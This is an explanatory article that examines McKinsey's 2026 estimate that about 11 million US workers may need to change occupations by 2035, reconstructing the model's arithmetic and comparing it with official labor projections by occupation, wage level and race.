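# McKinsey's estimate that 11 million US workers may need new occupations by 2035

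## The September 2026 report and its main terms

About 11 million US workers, roughly 7 percent of the country's employees, may have to leave a shrinking occupation for a different one by 2035. That is the central estimate of Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) in *Workforce in motion*, an 82-page report that the McKinsey Global Institute published on 29 September 2026. Dobbs, Manyika and Woetzel (2015), then directors of the institute, described it in *How U.S. companies can fill the skills gap* as the "business and research arm" of McKinsey & Company, the management consulting firm.

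María Jesús Ramírez, Kweilin Ellingrud, Tanguy Catlin, Diego Castresana and Anna Kortis wrote the report. Catlin directs the institute and is a senior partner at McKinsey, so the estimate is a consultancy's own projection, although the report sorts jobs by the categories of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that measures US employment.

In the base case (the central set of assumptions) used by Ramírez and colleagues, automation could reduce the demand for workers by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs over the decade, while growth elsewhere in the economy could add more than 40 million. The population is also aging, so there will be fewer workers to fill those jobs. They therefore do not forecast a shortage of jobs, but they worry about whether people in shrinking occupations can move into growing ones. They argue that millions could be left without work despite plentiful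 openings if those openings require skills or credentials that these people lack, are in the wrong place, or pay differently. A Fortune article, *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says* (Gioino, 2026), quotes them as describing the challenge as "mobility, not scarcity". They set out to estimate how many people would have to change occupation and how hard the available moves would be.

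In a footnote to the 11 million estimate, McKinsey describes its figures as "model outputs under a base set of assumptions, not measurements of observed change". Nobody could have counted these workers, since most of the decline in demand lies ahead. Under different assumptions about how fast employers adopt automation and how far adoption cuts their need for staff, the total ranges from 6 million to 16 million. McKinsey accordingly writes that automation "could" reduce demand and that workers "might" need to move, whereas Gioino's article opens by saying that AI and automation "will cut" demand for 36 million jobs.

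### Occupations and the demand for labor

An occupation is a specific kind of job in the official US classification, such as postal mail sorter. An occupational group is a broad family of occupations defined by the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Mail sorters belong to the office and administrative support group, along with secretaries and payroll clerks. The classification has 23 groups, and Ramírez and colleagues use 22 of them, leaving out the military. There are far more occupations than groups. A follow-up study that another McKinsey institute published in November 2026 covers about 900 occupations, according to EconoTimes' *McKinsey says AI may widen US mobility gaps by race*.

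Changing occupation is easy to confuse with changing occupational group. All of the 11 million would change occupation, but many could stay in their present group, as a mail sorter would by becoming a dispatcher. Others would have to move to another group, such as from office work to health care. Catlin (2026) puts these moves between groups at an average of 770,000 a year in *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*, a commentary written with Eric Kutcher, McKinsey's North America chair. Over ten years that comes to 7.7 million, or about 70 percent of the 11 million if nobody moves twice. Estrada (2026), in *McKinsey: Automation could absorb half of U.S. work hours by 2035*, gives the same 770,000 as the number of workers who may need to "change occupations" each year. Under that reading, the ten-year total would be more than 3 million short of the report's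 11 million.

Labor demand is the number of workers employers need, measured in full-time equivalents, so two half-time posts count as one. Demand can fall by one job without any particular person's job disappearing, for instance when software takes over a fifth of the work of each of five clerks. The drop in demand is the same whether the employer lays off one of the five or leaves the next vacancy unfilled. An occupation counts as declining if its modeled demand is lower in 2035 than today, and as growing if it is higher. Demand also differs from the number of people employed. Some of the jobs that Ramírez and colleagues expect to grow already have too few people willing to take them, so more demand for those jobs may not lead to more hiring.

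### Automation, displacement and augmentation

The report's glossary defines automation as any use of technology to do work that would otherwise take human effort, including AI as well as robots and software that involve no AI. The estimate also accounts for the effects of aging, rising living standards and infrastructure building on labor demand. *Around 11 million US workers may face AI displacement* (Gonzalez, 2026), a Semafor item published the same day as the report, attributes all 11 million moves to AI, a narrower cause than McKinsey modeled.

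Automation potential is the share of work hours that existing technology could in principle take over. In an earlier report from the same institute, *Agents, robots, and us*, Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) estimated it at about 57 percent for the United States. They stressed that this was "not a forecast of job losses" and that adoption might take decades. Automation adoption is the part of that potential that employers have put to use by a given date. Suitable software can be available for years before it costs less than the staff or before a company reorganizes the work around it.

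EconoTimes reports that McKinsey distinguishes two effects of automating work hours, displacement and augmentation. Displacement reduces the employer's need for people. Augmentation supports workers without reducing that need, because higher productivity, new activities or something else absorbs the time it frees. Gioino (2026), in *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers*, gives McKinsey's example of work open to displacement, answering a routine billing question. The task is standardized, its result is easy to check, and a mistake does little harm. Adjusting a patient's medication dose has none of those features, so the technology is more likely to assist the person who decides the dose.

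Ramírez and colleagues cite the electronic spreadsheet as an earlier example. From the late 1970s, it did in seconds the arithmetic that had taken an accounting clerk a day. Clerical jobs built on manual calculation disappeared, but accountants kept theirs because faster calculation made their judgment more valuable, which gave them other work to do in the time saved. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects their profession to grow faster than average over the next decade.

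### Transitioning workers and pathways

A transitioning worker is someone who moves to a different occupation after demand falls in their previous one. The base case has 11 million transitioning workers. This figure excludes a clerk who remains a clerk, however much the daily tasks change, and a nurse who chooses to leave a growing occupation.

A pathway is a possible move from one occupation to another. The authors rate each on four conditions:

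- demand for workers in the new occupation
- skill overlap, which they also call skill adjacency: the share of the skills required in the new occupation that the worker already has
- whether the worker's pay holds up
- the time it takes to earn any credentials that the law requires

Skill overlap depends on the direction of the move, because it is measured against the skills used in the new occupation. Catlin and Kutcher put a dishwasher's overlap with the work of a home health aide at only about 20 percent. The figure would be different for an aide who became a dishwasher.

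A credential is a degree, license, certificate or other qualification that the law requires or employers prefer. The fourth condition covers only credentials that the law requires. McKinsey counts a degree that employers only prefer separately, as one of the barriers that can worsen or block a pathway. It uses the ratings to sort pathways into direct, winding and unpaved ones. A direct pathway is a move into a growing occupation with little retraining and no loss of pay.

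### Three figures that press accounts run together

Estrada opens the column by saying that AI could automate more than half of US work hours over the next decade, and within a few paragraphs cites 36 million jobs and 11 million people. The first figure measures hours, the second labor demand and the third people. A reader could easily mistake them for successive estimates of the same loss, even though Estrada adds that half the workforce will not disappear.

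The "more than half" is probably a different quantity from the 57 percent of Yee and colleagues. Their figure is the potential for automation with the technology of late 2025, while other McKinsey numbers suggest that the newer one is adoption by 2035. According to Gioino's November article, automation could reduce US work hours by 21 percent, and displacement makes up 36 to 41 percent of the hours that automation takes over, depending on the racial group. If the 21 percent is the displaced part, automation takes over between 0.21 / 0.41 and 0.21 / 0.36 of all hours, or 51 to 58 percent. This inference relies on rounded numbers, but it fits "more than half" closely. It would also mean that the 2026 base case allows about ten years for a level of adoption for which Yee and colleagues had allowed decades.

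The 21 percent, which EconoTimes traces to the September report, is the reduction in labor demand. It appears to be the 36 million jobs expressed as a percentage, since the two figures match if the economy has about 170 million full-time equivalents. (The 11 million at 7 percent would imply a base nearer 157 million, but rounding can explain the difference.) The remaining three-fifths or so of the automated hours are augmentation and do not reduce labor demand. The 36 million is a gross figure, before any growth elsewhere. It does not measure how many people will lose a job, because it adds up hours across the whole economy, including parts of jobs that will continue. Estrada attributes the 36 million to "technological and economic changes", while Ramírez and colleagues attribute it to automation alone.

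The 11 million is smaller still because, according to the report, much of the shift would occur within occupations. Suppose automation takes over paperwork equal to 100 full-time nursing jobs in a city, while an aging population creates a need for 150 more nurses. Those 100 jobs count toward the national figure of 36 million, but nursing in that city has grown and no nurse has to leave it. A person counts toward the 11 million only if demand for their whole occupation falls overall and they have to find work in another one. In the base case, that happens to about three people for every ten jobs' worth of demand that automation removes.

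### The denominator of "one in seven"

The report's other widely quoted result is that one in seven workers has a direct pathway to a growing job, but it is unclear whether this means all US workers or only those changing occupations. The opening summary first states that "one in seven workers could have a direct pathway into growing jobs", which on its face means a seventh of everyone employed in the United States. The next sentence limits the figure to transitioning workers, all of whom have some route into growing work, though only about one in seven can take it with little or no retraining. The broad wording returns later, in a sentence whose first half is about almost every worker "in the US economy". The same summary adds to the confusion by stating that more than 70 percent of "workers" need some reinvention, because new tasks may fill over 15 percent of their time. That figure does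 cover the whole workforce, including people who never change jobs.

The one in seven with a direct pathway are a share of the workers who may need to switch occupations, not of all workers. Gioino's October article refers to "one in seven displaced workers", and the November article gives about 14 percent of the workers who may need to switch. The breakdown by pay supports this reading. About 10 percent of those earning less than $38,000 a year have a direct pathway, against almost 40 percent in the top wage bracket. If the brackets are fifths of the whole workforce, like the wage quintiles McKinsey uses elsewhere, the average over all workers could hardly be below 16 percent, even if the four lower fifths were all at 10. An average of 14 percent therefore requires a group made up mostly of low-paid workers. The 11 million fit that description, since McKinsey estimates that a low-paid worker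 is 7.6 times as likely as a high-paid worker to be among them.

A seventh of the 11 million workers is about 1.6 million. The other 9.4 million or so would have to do more retraining, take a pay cut or earn a new credential to move into a growing job.

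## How the model arrives at 11 million

McKinsey starts with the hours people work today, estimates what share of them machines will take over by 2035, and then estimates how much of that automation will reduce the number of workers employers need. It then adds the jobs that growth elsewhere could create and compares gains with losses for each occupation. The 11 million are the workers left over in occupations that lose more jobs than they gain.

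### From occupations to automatable hours

The modelers work with activities because nearly every occupation combines several tasks, and a machine may be able to do only some of them. EconoTimes reports that for the November follow-up, which drew on the September research, McKinsey mapped activities across about 900 occupations and compared labor demand in 2025 with demand in 2035. Researchers usually build such maps from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks and skills in each occupation. The McKinsey Global Institute's *Generative AI and the future of work in America* (2023) lists O*NET as a source, along with employment data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and a Census Bureau household survey.

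The next step is to judge whether existing technology could perform each activity. Yee and colleagues did this in *Agents, robots, and us*, the November 2025 report that is the source of the figure of 57 percent of US work hours. They divided the automatable work between "agents", software for activities that need only nonphysical capabilities, and "robots", machines for physical work. Agents account for 44 of the 57 percentage points and robots for 13, according to Consultant's Mind (2026), a management consulting blog. The remaining 43 percent of hours includes much caregiving work. According to NTD's *AI Could Replace 57 Percent of All US Work Hours*, the report's technical appendix estimates that about 70 percent of caregiving tasks need hands-on abilities that today's agents and robots lack.

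Experts disagree about what technology can already do, so the estimate depends on whose judgment the modelers adopt. The European edition of the study by Yee and colleagues bases its main estimate on the "late scenario", the more cautious end of the expert opinions. The early scenario puts the worldwide technical potential at 60 to 70 percent of work hours. If the US figure follows the same convention, 57 percent is a low estimate of what machines could do in 2025, and it excludes anything invented since.

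### From potential to adoption

According to the headline of Lichtenberg's *McKinsey explains why AI won't take your job* (2025), AI "can already automate" 57 percent of US work hours, but the estimate of 11 million counts only the part that employers have put to use by 2035. McKinsey Global Institute's *Jobs lost, jobs gained* (2017) gave technical, economic and social reasons why adoption lags behind potential. Consultant's Mind quotes examples of this lag that McKinsey gave more recently: electricity took more than 30 years to spread, and in 2023 only about one company in five ran most of its applications in the cloud, which had been on sale since the mid-2000s.

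The base case is much faster than that. The displaced shares for the four racial groups, weighted by each group's rough share of the workforce, average about 38 percent. That narrows the range for hours automated by 2035 from 51 to 58 percent down to about 55 percent. That pace is more plausible if the technology keeps improving, because 55 percent of hours is nearly all that 2025 technology could automate but would be a smaller share of what is possible in 2035.

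The pace agrees with the midpoint scenario in McKinsey's *Skills reset for the AI age*, in which a quarter to a third of work hours are automated within five years. Another five years at the same speed would bring the total to between 50 and 67 percent. But both projections come from the same firm and probably from related models, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

Adoption also varies with the kind of work. An insurance office can adopt software without new buildings or machinery, but robots need both, and EconoTimes notes that these costs may slow the automation of physical tasks. Catlin and Kutcher report that McKinsey expects about 80 percent of current hours in office and administrative support to be automated by 2035. The 55 percent average therefore includes some occupations where most of the work would be automated and others where little would be.

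### Dividing automated hours into displaced and augmented

The next multiplication converts automated hours into lost demand for workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2026) puts total employment in 2025 at 170.3 million jobs. If automation takes over 55 percent of the work, that equals about 94 million jobs. Displacement accounts for 38 percent of that, or about 36 million jobs, which matches McKinsey's figure. The other 58 million or so count as augmentation.

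The base case assumes that employers automate a third of the nation's working hours without reducing staff. The result is very sensitive to this assumption. Each percentage point that moves from augmentation to displacement removes another 0.9 million jobs, and an even split would raise the number of jobs lost to automation from 36 million to 47 million.

McKinsey's tests for displacement (whether work is standardized, easily checked and low-stakes) are sensible guides to whether an employer can let a machine work unsupervised. They are less useful for predicting what the employer will do next. An insurer that can settle simple claims at a tenth of the old cost might sell more policies and keep all its clerks. A hospital with a shrinking budget might cut nursing jobs once software speeds up the paperwork, even though mistakes in nursing are dangerous.

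McKinsey's definition of augmentation partly allows for this, since it includes higher productivity and new activities that absorb the time saved. But this means that what looks like a rating of tasks also depends on a forecast of demand, which creates a risk of double counting. Suppose nurses use the time they save to treat more patients. If the modelers classify those hours as augmented for that reason and also count the same patients as new demand for nurses, they will underestimate job losses.

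McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* reports that 32 percent of respondents to the company's 2025 global survey expected AI to reduce their organization's head count, but only 14 percent reported a reduction a year later. Two-thirds of the 2026 respondents had seen little or no AI-related change in total employment. These results are consistent with a model in which most automation is augmentation, but they are equally consistent with slow adoption. The survey also counts respondents, not hours or jobs, so it cannot show whether 38 percent is the right share. Expectations of cuts have since risen, with 39 percent of respondents now anticipating them over the next year.

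### Adding new demand

McKinsey weighs the 36 million against about 41 million jobs' worth of new demand. Ramírez and colleagues expect an aging population and rising living standards to increase demand for workers in what they call the "human economy", where jobs are often hard to automate and already short of staff. The AI boom and the need to modernize infrastructure increase demand for construction and technical work. They also expect AI to create jobs that nobody can yet imagine, as earlier general-purpose technologies did.

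The official projections best support the first of these sources. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects private health care and social assistance to add 2.2 million jobs by 2035, about 37 percent of all net growth. Services for the elderly and people with disabilities account for 625,000 of those jobs. Construction adds 411,000. AI infrastructure directly adds far fewer, with 120,000 new jobs in data processing, web hosting and related services. Professional, scientific and technical services grow by 927,000, partly because of demand for AI systems and consulting. These are net changes, so they are much smaller than McKinsey's gross figure of 41 million and cannot confirm it. They suggest, however, that aging will create many more jobs than data centers will.

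Much of the 41 million would come from older and richer customers even if AI had never been invented. The headline of Catlin and Kutcher's commentary therefore goes further than the model when it credits AI with "creating more jobs than automation displaces".

The 41 million new jobs must already allow for the automation of the new work. If they were instead the jobs needed to meet new demand with today's methods, automation would cut 21 percent from them as well as from existing jobs. Total demand in 2035 would then be about 167 million jobs (170.3 plus 41, times 0.79), roughly 3 million fewer than in 2025, whereas McKinsey expects more jobs in 2035 than today.

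### Netting within each occupation

In the last step, the modelers compare the jobs that automation removes from each occupation with the jobs that growth adds. If automation removes more than growth adds, the difference is the number of people who must leave the occupation. If growth adds more, nobody has to leave, and the surplus does not offset losses in other occupations. The McKinsey Global Institute stated this rule in a 2023 footnote, defining transitions as jobs in "net declining occupations". In a second footnote, it warned that employment may fall in particular occupations even where a broader category is growing.

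If the 2026 report keeps that rule, its totals fit together as follows:

| | Million jobs |
|---|---|
| Removed by automation | 36 |
| Offset by new demand in the same occupation | 25 |
| Net loss in declining occupations | 11 |
| New demand in all occupations | 41 |
| Used up in offsetting automation in the same occupation | 25 |
| Net gain in growing occupations | 16 |
| Net gain for the whole economy | 5 |

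The growing occupations therefore need about 16 million more workers, enough to take in all 11 million people who have to change occupation and leave about 5 million openings. Jobs that nobody can yet imagine belong to no existing occupation, so they can add to the 16 million but cannot offset a decline in any current occupation.

### One occupation from start to finish

Take an invented occupation, records clerk, with one million full-time jobs. The modelers divide the clerks' time into four activities and rate each one.

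| Activity | Share of hours | Automated by 2035 | Displaced share of automated hours | Jobs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entering and matching records | 40% | 80% | 60% | 192,000 |
| Answering routine questions | 25% | 80% | 50% | 100,000 |
| Resolving disputes and errors | 20% | 40% | 10% | 8,000 |
| Meeting other departments | 15% | 0% | none | 0 |
| Whole occupation | 100% | 60% | 50% | 300,000 |

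Automation takes over work equal to 600,000 of the 1 million clerk jobs, and half of that work is displacement. Employers would then need 700,000 clerks for the present volume of business. Business growth adds demand for another 120,000, which brings demand in 2035 to 820,000, so 180,000 clerks have to find a different occupation.

The next table changes the pace of adoption and the displaced share while growth stays at 120,000.

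| Case | Hours automated | Displaced share | Jobs removed | People who must leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | 60% | 50% | 300,000 | 180,000 |
| Slower adoption | 45% | 50% | 225,000 | 105,000 |
| Faster adoption | 75% | 50% | 375,000 | 255,000 |
| Less displacement | 60% | 40% | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| More displacement | 60% | 60% | 360,000 | 240,000 |
| Slower, with less displacement | 45% | 40% | 180,000 | 60,000 |
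| Faster, with more displacement | 75% | 60% | 450,000 | 330,000 |

Reducing adoption by a quarter lowers the number of movers by 42 percent. The same 120,000 new jobs are subtracted in every case, so the full reduction comes out of the smaller number that remains. An error in an early step therefore becomes a larger percentage error in the final figure.

### What the range of 6 to 16 million covers

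McKinsey's national range comes from varying the same two assumptions, the pace of adoption and its effect on labor demand. The range runs from 6 million to 16 million, about 45 percent either side of the 11 million base case. McKinsey may have varied the assumptions by a much smaller percentage.

If new demand stays the same, each additional job that automation removes can force at most one more person to change occupations. Raising the total from 11 million to 16 million would therefore require automation to remove at least 5 million more jobs, a 14 percent increase from 36 million to 41 million. Raising adoption from 55 to 63 percent would produce that increase, as would raising the displaced share from 38 to 43 percent. The increase would have to be larger in practice, because some of the additional losses would be in occupations that still grow overall, which no one would have to leave.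 If only half of the additional losses were in shrinking occupations, adoption would have to reach about 70 percent.

Those values are not extreme, but adoption could also fall well short of the base case. If employers took ten years to reach the level that *Skills reset for the AI age* expects in five, automation would cover about 30 percent of hours. The clerks in the invented example would then lose 150,000 jobs instead of 300,000, and only 30,000 of them would have to leave the occupation, a sixth of the central result. A national total below 6 million is therefore quite possible if AI spreads as slowly as cloud computing did. The total would exceed 16 million if employers displaced half of the automated hours and most of the additional losses fell on occupations that are already shrinking.

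The range is best read as a set of scenarios, since McKinsey assigns no probability to it. It reflects only uncertainty about automation, so allowing for errors in the forecast of new demand would widen it.

### Whether the net gain of 5 million is a finding

Modelers can estimate job losses and gains independently and calculate total employment from them. Or they can take the 2035 total from an official forecast and adjust the new demand until the gains and losses match it. If McKinsey used the second method, it assumed the net gain of 5 million rather than estimating it.

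The starting point almost certainly comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Twenty-one percent of its 170.3 million jobs is 35.8 million, which rounds to McKinsey's 36 million. The match is more telling because McKinsey says it counts full-time equivalents. That should have produced a smaller base, since the bureau counts a part-time job as a whole job.

The evidence on the 2035 total is less clear. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a gain of 5.9 million jobs, or 3.5 percent, down from 10.9 percent in the previous decade. McKinsey's gain is 5 million, the difference between 36 million and 41 million, but both figures are rounded, so the actual gain could be anywhere from 4 to 6 million. Gioino's November article gives McKinsey's projected growth in work hours for each racial group, from 1.4 percent for Latino workers to 5.8 percent for Asian workers. Weighted by workforce shares,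 these rates average about 3 percent, which gives a more precise estimate of 5.1 million jobs. That is close to the bureau's figure. The bureau published its latest projections only a month before McKinsey's report, so McKinsey may well have used an earlier edition.

Ramírez and colleagues write that the country will have more jobs in 2035 "but with fewer workers". However, the bureau projects 5.9 million more filled jobs, which would normally require more workers. Either McKinsey uses a different population forecast, or it means fewer workers relative to the number of jobs.

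McKinsey may have anchored its total to the official projections, but the mix of occupations must be its own work. The official projections show only four of the 22 occupational groups shrinking, and the largest fall, in office and administrative support, is 4 percent. They also show transportation and material moving growing by 4.3 percent, while McKinsey expects transportation to be among the fields where the decline is concentrated.

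The total is probably anchored, though it could be a coincidence, so it would be unwise to cite the 5 million as evidence that the economy will replace the jobs AI removes. If the total is anchored, a model in which automation removed 50 million jobs would show 55 million new ones, because new jobs would have to make up the difference. People who worry about mass unemployment doubt that demand can grow that fast, and anchoring the total would build in the assumption that it can.

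The estimate of 11 million is more robust. If the net gain disappeared and new demand came to only 36 million jobs, the missing 5 million jobs could add at most 5 million movers, and only if all of those jobs came from occupations that were shrinking or about to shrink. Many would come from fast-growing fields such as health care, so the actual increase would be smaller. The number of movers would therefore probably stay within McKinsey's published range even if total employment didn't grow.

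Anchoring could also distort the count because the official projections already allow for some effects of technology. For example, the bureau projects a small decline in retail trade because it expects e-commerce to keep limiting employment in shops. If McKinsey started from the official growth rate for each occupation and then subtracted the jobs lost to automation, it would count some of those losses twice and overstate the number of people who would need new occupations.

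### Moves and losses outside the count

The netting step uses national totals, so it cancels job losses in one place against gains in another. If employers in Ohio cut 10,000 warehouse jobs and employers in Texas add 10,000, total warehouse employment stays the same and the model counts no one as needing a new occupation, even though the Ohio workers have lost their jobs. New demand offsets the loss of 25 million jobs, but some of the people in those jobs will still have to change employer or move to another state, and McKinsey's 11 million includes none of those moves.

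The estimate also depends on how finely the modelers divide the workforce. If they used 22 broad groups instead of 900 occupations, the total would fall, because growth in some jobs would offset many of the declines in others in the same group. The total would rise with 5,000 narrower job titles. Nine hundred is a reasonable choice because it roughly matches how people think of their own occupations, but nothing about the labor market requires that number.

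The model compares only 2025 with 2035, so it misses changes in between. If employers cut an occupation heavily until 2030 and then hired again as demand recovered, the model would show little or no change. The official projections have the same gap, since the bureau publishes no figures for 2026 to 2034.

The subtraction yields a number of jobs, which McKinsey reports as a number of workers. Under the 2023 definition, a clerk who retires and isn't replaced adds as much to the total as a clerk who is laid off at 40. If the 2026 model works the same way, far fewer than 11 million people could actually have to change occupations.

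## Which occupations shrink and who works in them

Most of the workers McKinsey expects to need a new occupation are in office and administrative support, retail and sales, or transportation and logistics. Sina's *麦肯锡：到2035年，约1100万美国劳动者或因AI替代岗位而需转行* (2026), a Chinese news item about the report, gives customer service representatives, cashiers and warehouse workers as examples. Much of the work in these jobs is repetitive and easy to check, and much of it is poorly paid.

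The official classification puts some jobs where a reader might not expect them. It counts mail carriers, who spend the day outdoors, as office and administrative support workers, along with mail sorters. Hand packers are in transportation and material moving, although many never leave the warehouse.

### Office hours and office jobs

Office and administrative support faces the largest job losses of any occupational group, according to Catlin and Kutcher. Estrada warns that automating about 80 percent of the group's hours does not mean losing 80 percent of its jobs. If displacement accounts for 38 percent of automated office hours, the average across the economy, employers would need about 30 percent fewer office workers for the same volume of work (0.80 × 0.38).

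New demand offsets some of the loss. The 41 million new jobs McKinsey estimates equal 24 percent of current employment. If office occupations received a proportional share of them, their employment would shrink by only about 6 percent.

Both assumptions are probably too favorable to office workers. McKinsey considers routine clerical tasks the most open to displacement, so their displaced share should be above average. Much of the new demand comes from elderly patients and building projects, which need nurses and electricians more than clerks. The table shows how the result changes with less favorable values.

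| Displaced share of automated office hours | Labor demand removed | Net change if new demand is 24% | Net change if new demand is 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38% | 30% | −6% | −18% |
| 50% | 40% | −16% | −28% |
| 60% | 48% | −24% | −36% |

Even in the most severe of these cases, only a little over a third of the jobs disappear, but that would be a huge change for one of the country's largest occupational groups.

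The same arithmetic explains how technology work can be highly automated and still grow. NTD lists certain programming jobs, along with administrative and paralegal work, among occupations with daily tasks that software alone could automate. Yet the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that computer and mathematical occupations will grow 7.3 percent by 2035, twice the rate for all jobs.

An occupation grows when the percentage rise in demand for its work exceeds the share of its hours that is automated multiplied by the share of those automated hours that is displaced. If automation takes over 70 percent of programmers' hours and a quarter of those hours are displaced, employers need 17.5 percent fewer programmers for the same volume of work. If demand for software also rises by 25 percent, the occupation grows by 7.5 percent. If half of the automated hours were displaced instead, it would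 shrink by 10 percent.

The two kinds of work may also differ in how demand responds to lower costs. Many companies would commission more software if it were cheaper, but few would send more invoices because processing them costs less.

McKinsey expects AI mostly to help people do their jobs in management and law, too. Estrada adds that AI may bring new duties, such as checking its output and redesigning workflows, which would absorb some of the time it saves. The official projections fit this view better for management than for law, with management jobs growing by 6.2 percent and legal jobs by 2.9 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for all jobs.

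### The steepest declines and the official projections

McKinsey expects labor demand in postal mail sorting and processing to drop by more than 50 percent by 2035, the sharpest fall it has quantified. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected no decline that steep in its previous projections, for 2024 to 2034. The fastest-declining occupation in those projections was word processors, the people who type up documents, at 36 percent, according to The News International's *10 jobs expected to disappear by 2035* (2026), so mail sorters must have had a smaller projected loss.

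The figures for hand packers, mail carriers and dishwashers come from the same November 2026 follow-up study, which highlights these occupations because of who works in them. All three appear to be among the occupations with the steepest declines. Dishwashers are in the food preparation and serving group, so not all of the worst-affected jobs are in the three main groups.

A steep percentage decline in a small occupation can affect fewer people than a mild one in a large occupation. Cashiers have the largest loss in the earlier official projections, according to *The Vanishing Jobs*, an analysis by the college advising firm College Transitions. They lose 313,000 jobs, more than the next two occupations combined. Reaching 11 million would still take about 35 occupations with losses that large.

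The next table compares the official projections for 2025 to 2035 with the groups where McKinsey expects employment declines or growth to be concentrated.

| Occupational group | Official projection | McKinsey |
|---|---|---|
| Office and administrative support | −4.0% | Declining |
| Sales and related | −1.4% | Declining |
| Transportation and material moving | +4.3% | Declining |
| Construction and extraction | +5.1% | Growing |
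| Management | +6.2% | Growing |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | +8.0% | Growing |
| Healthcare support | +13.3% | Growing |

The two forecasts agree on the direction of change everywhere except transportation. They may differ there partly because one covers a group of occupations and the other a single occupation, and packers could lose jobs even if transportation employment grows overall. The bureau is also optimistic because it expects online shopping to increase shipments and deliveries.

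McKinsey used to share that view, and in its 2023 report on generative AI it expected e-commerce to bring gains in transportation services. People still shop online, so the most likely reason for the change is that McKinsey now expects robots to do more of the work.

Forecasts for manual jobs are less certain than those for clerical ones, because offices can automate record keeping with software that already exists. According to McKinsey's November 2025 report, as quoted by NTD, robots would still need to master fine motor control, "such as grasping delicate objects". Dishwashers handle wet glasses and packers handle goods of many shapes, so these jobs will decline steeply only if robots improve and restaurants and warehouses buy them.

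### Where demand grows

Ramírez and colleagues expect much of the increase in labor demand to be in healthcare, construction and management. The official projections support this forecast most strongly for healthcare. Healthcare support and healthcare practitioners are projected to be the two fastest-growing occupational groups and to account for almost a third of all new jobs through 2035. The bureau attributes this growth to an aging population and to chronic conditions such as heart disease and diabetes.

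Growing jobs also tend to pay better. McKinsey expects roughly 60 percent of growing employment to be in the top two wage quintiles, which contain the best-paid 40 percent of the workforce.

Healthcare support is a large exception. Catlin and Kutcher note that 92 percent of these jobs, which include home health aides, are in the bottom two quintiles. Healthcare growth therefore includes many jobs that a former cashier might be able to get but that would do little to raise their income.

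Richard Florida, an urban studies scholar who was not involved in the research, told Gioino that he expects displaced service workers to move into "wellness" jobs, such as fitness and dermatology. Official projections fit his view for the wellness jobs that are in healthcare, but give less support for the rest. Employment in personal care and service, which includes fitness trainers, is projected to grow by 4.4 percent, only slightly faster than employment as a whole.

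### The concentration among low-paid workers

According to Ramírez and colleagues, more than 70 percent of declining employment could be in the bottom two wage quintiles, which contain only 40 percent of workers.

By a rough calculation, about 12 percent of workers in the bottom two quintiles would need a new occupation, compared with 3.5 percent in the top three and 7 percent of all workers. This assumes that the 11 million transitions are distributed in the same way as declining employment, with exactly 70 percent in the bottom two quintiles.

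Gioino reports that McKinsey itself estimates low-paid workers are 7.6 times as likely as high-paid workers to have to change occupation. That ratio probably compares the two ends of the pay scale. A risk of about 14 percent in the lowest quintile and just under 2 percent in the highest would produce it and still match the averages above. Even then, about six in seven of the lowest-paid workers would not have to change occupation.

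The ratio was larger in the 2023 report, which estimated that workers in lower-wage jobs were up to 14 times as likely as the highest-paid to need a new occupation by 2030. The fall from 14 to 7.6 is weak evidence that the risk has moved up the pay scale, because the two reports cover different periods and "up to" suggests that the earlier figure describes an extreme comparison. One possible explanation for the fall is that AI has become able to do more well-paid work since the earlier report.

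### Black, Latino and rural workers

The McKinsey Institute for Economic Mobility published its follow-up, *Advancing US economic mobility in the age of AI*, in November 2026. According to EconoTimes, the researchers combined the September estimates with data from the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the American Community Survey, a large Census Bureau household survey. The September model gives an outlook for each occupation, and the survey shows who works in it.

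McKinsey estimates that Black and Latino workers are about 20 percent more likely than White workers to need a new occupation by 2035. This gap is much smaller than the gap between pay levels. If the average risk is 7 percent, the risk is roughly 8 percent for Black and Latino workers and between 6 and 7 percent for White workers.

The gap arises because these groups hold different jobs. Black workers hold 37 percent of mail sorting and processing jobs, about three times their share of the workforce. They are also overrepresented in each of the six occupations with the steepest projected declines. Latino workers hold 43 percent of hand packing jobs, which is 2.3 times their share of the workforce according to Gioino's November article.

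McKinsey expects automation to take over about the same share of hours in every racial group, but the portion of those hours that is displaced varies by group. The table combines the published figures with the earlier inference that automation takes over about 55 percent of all hours. For each group, the demand removed plus the projected net growth equals the new demand the model must include.

| Workers | Displaced share of automated hours | Labor demand removed | Projected net growth in hours | Implied new demand |
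|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40% | 22.0% | 2.1% | 24.1% |
| Latino | 41% | 22.6% | 1.4% | 24.0% |
| White | 37% | 20.4% | 3.4% | 23.8% |
| Asian | 36% | 19.8% | 5.8% | 25.6% |

New demand is almost the same for Black, Latino and White workers. On these figures, Black and Latino workers have slower net growth because automation removes more of their current work, not because they are missing from growing fields. Asian workers differ from White workers mainly in new demand, which fits their large presence in technology and medicine. The inputs are rounded, so differences of a few tenths of a point are not meaningful.

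The table also helps explain how a small difference in displacement becomes a 20 percent gap. The displaced share is only 8 percent higher for Black workers than for White workers, and 11 percent higher for Latino workers. But workers have to change occupation only where job losses exceed new demand, and subtracting similar amounts of new demand from slightly different losses makes the percentage gap larger.

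Physical work is a less convincing explanation for the gap. It makes up 35 percent of Black workers' hours and 39 percent of Latino workers' hours, compared with 26 percent of White workers' hours, but Duwain Pinder, a McKinsey partner, told Gioino that displacement "doesn't vary significantly between cognitive and physical work". If so, the higher displaced shares must come mostly from how routine the tasks are, whether physical or cognitive.

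The amount of physical work in a job matters more for timing. If robots spread more slowly than McKinsey assumes because equipment is expensive, Black and Latino workers would keep more of their current work than it estimates, and the racial gap would narrow.

The same applies to rural workers, who spend 34 percent of their hours on physical tasks, compared with 28 percent for urban workers. Rural workers hold 28 percent of both mail carrier and dishwashing jobs, though only about a fifth of Americans live in areas that the Census Bureau classes as rural. Losing such a job may be harder in a small town with few other employers.

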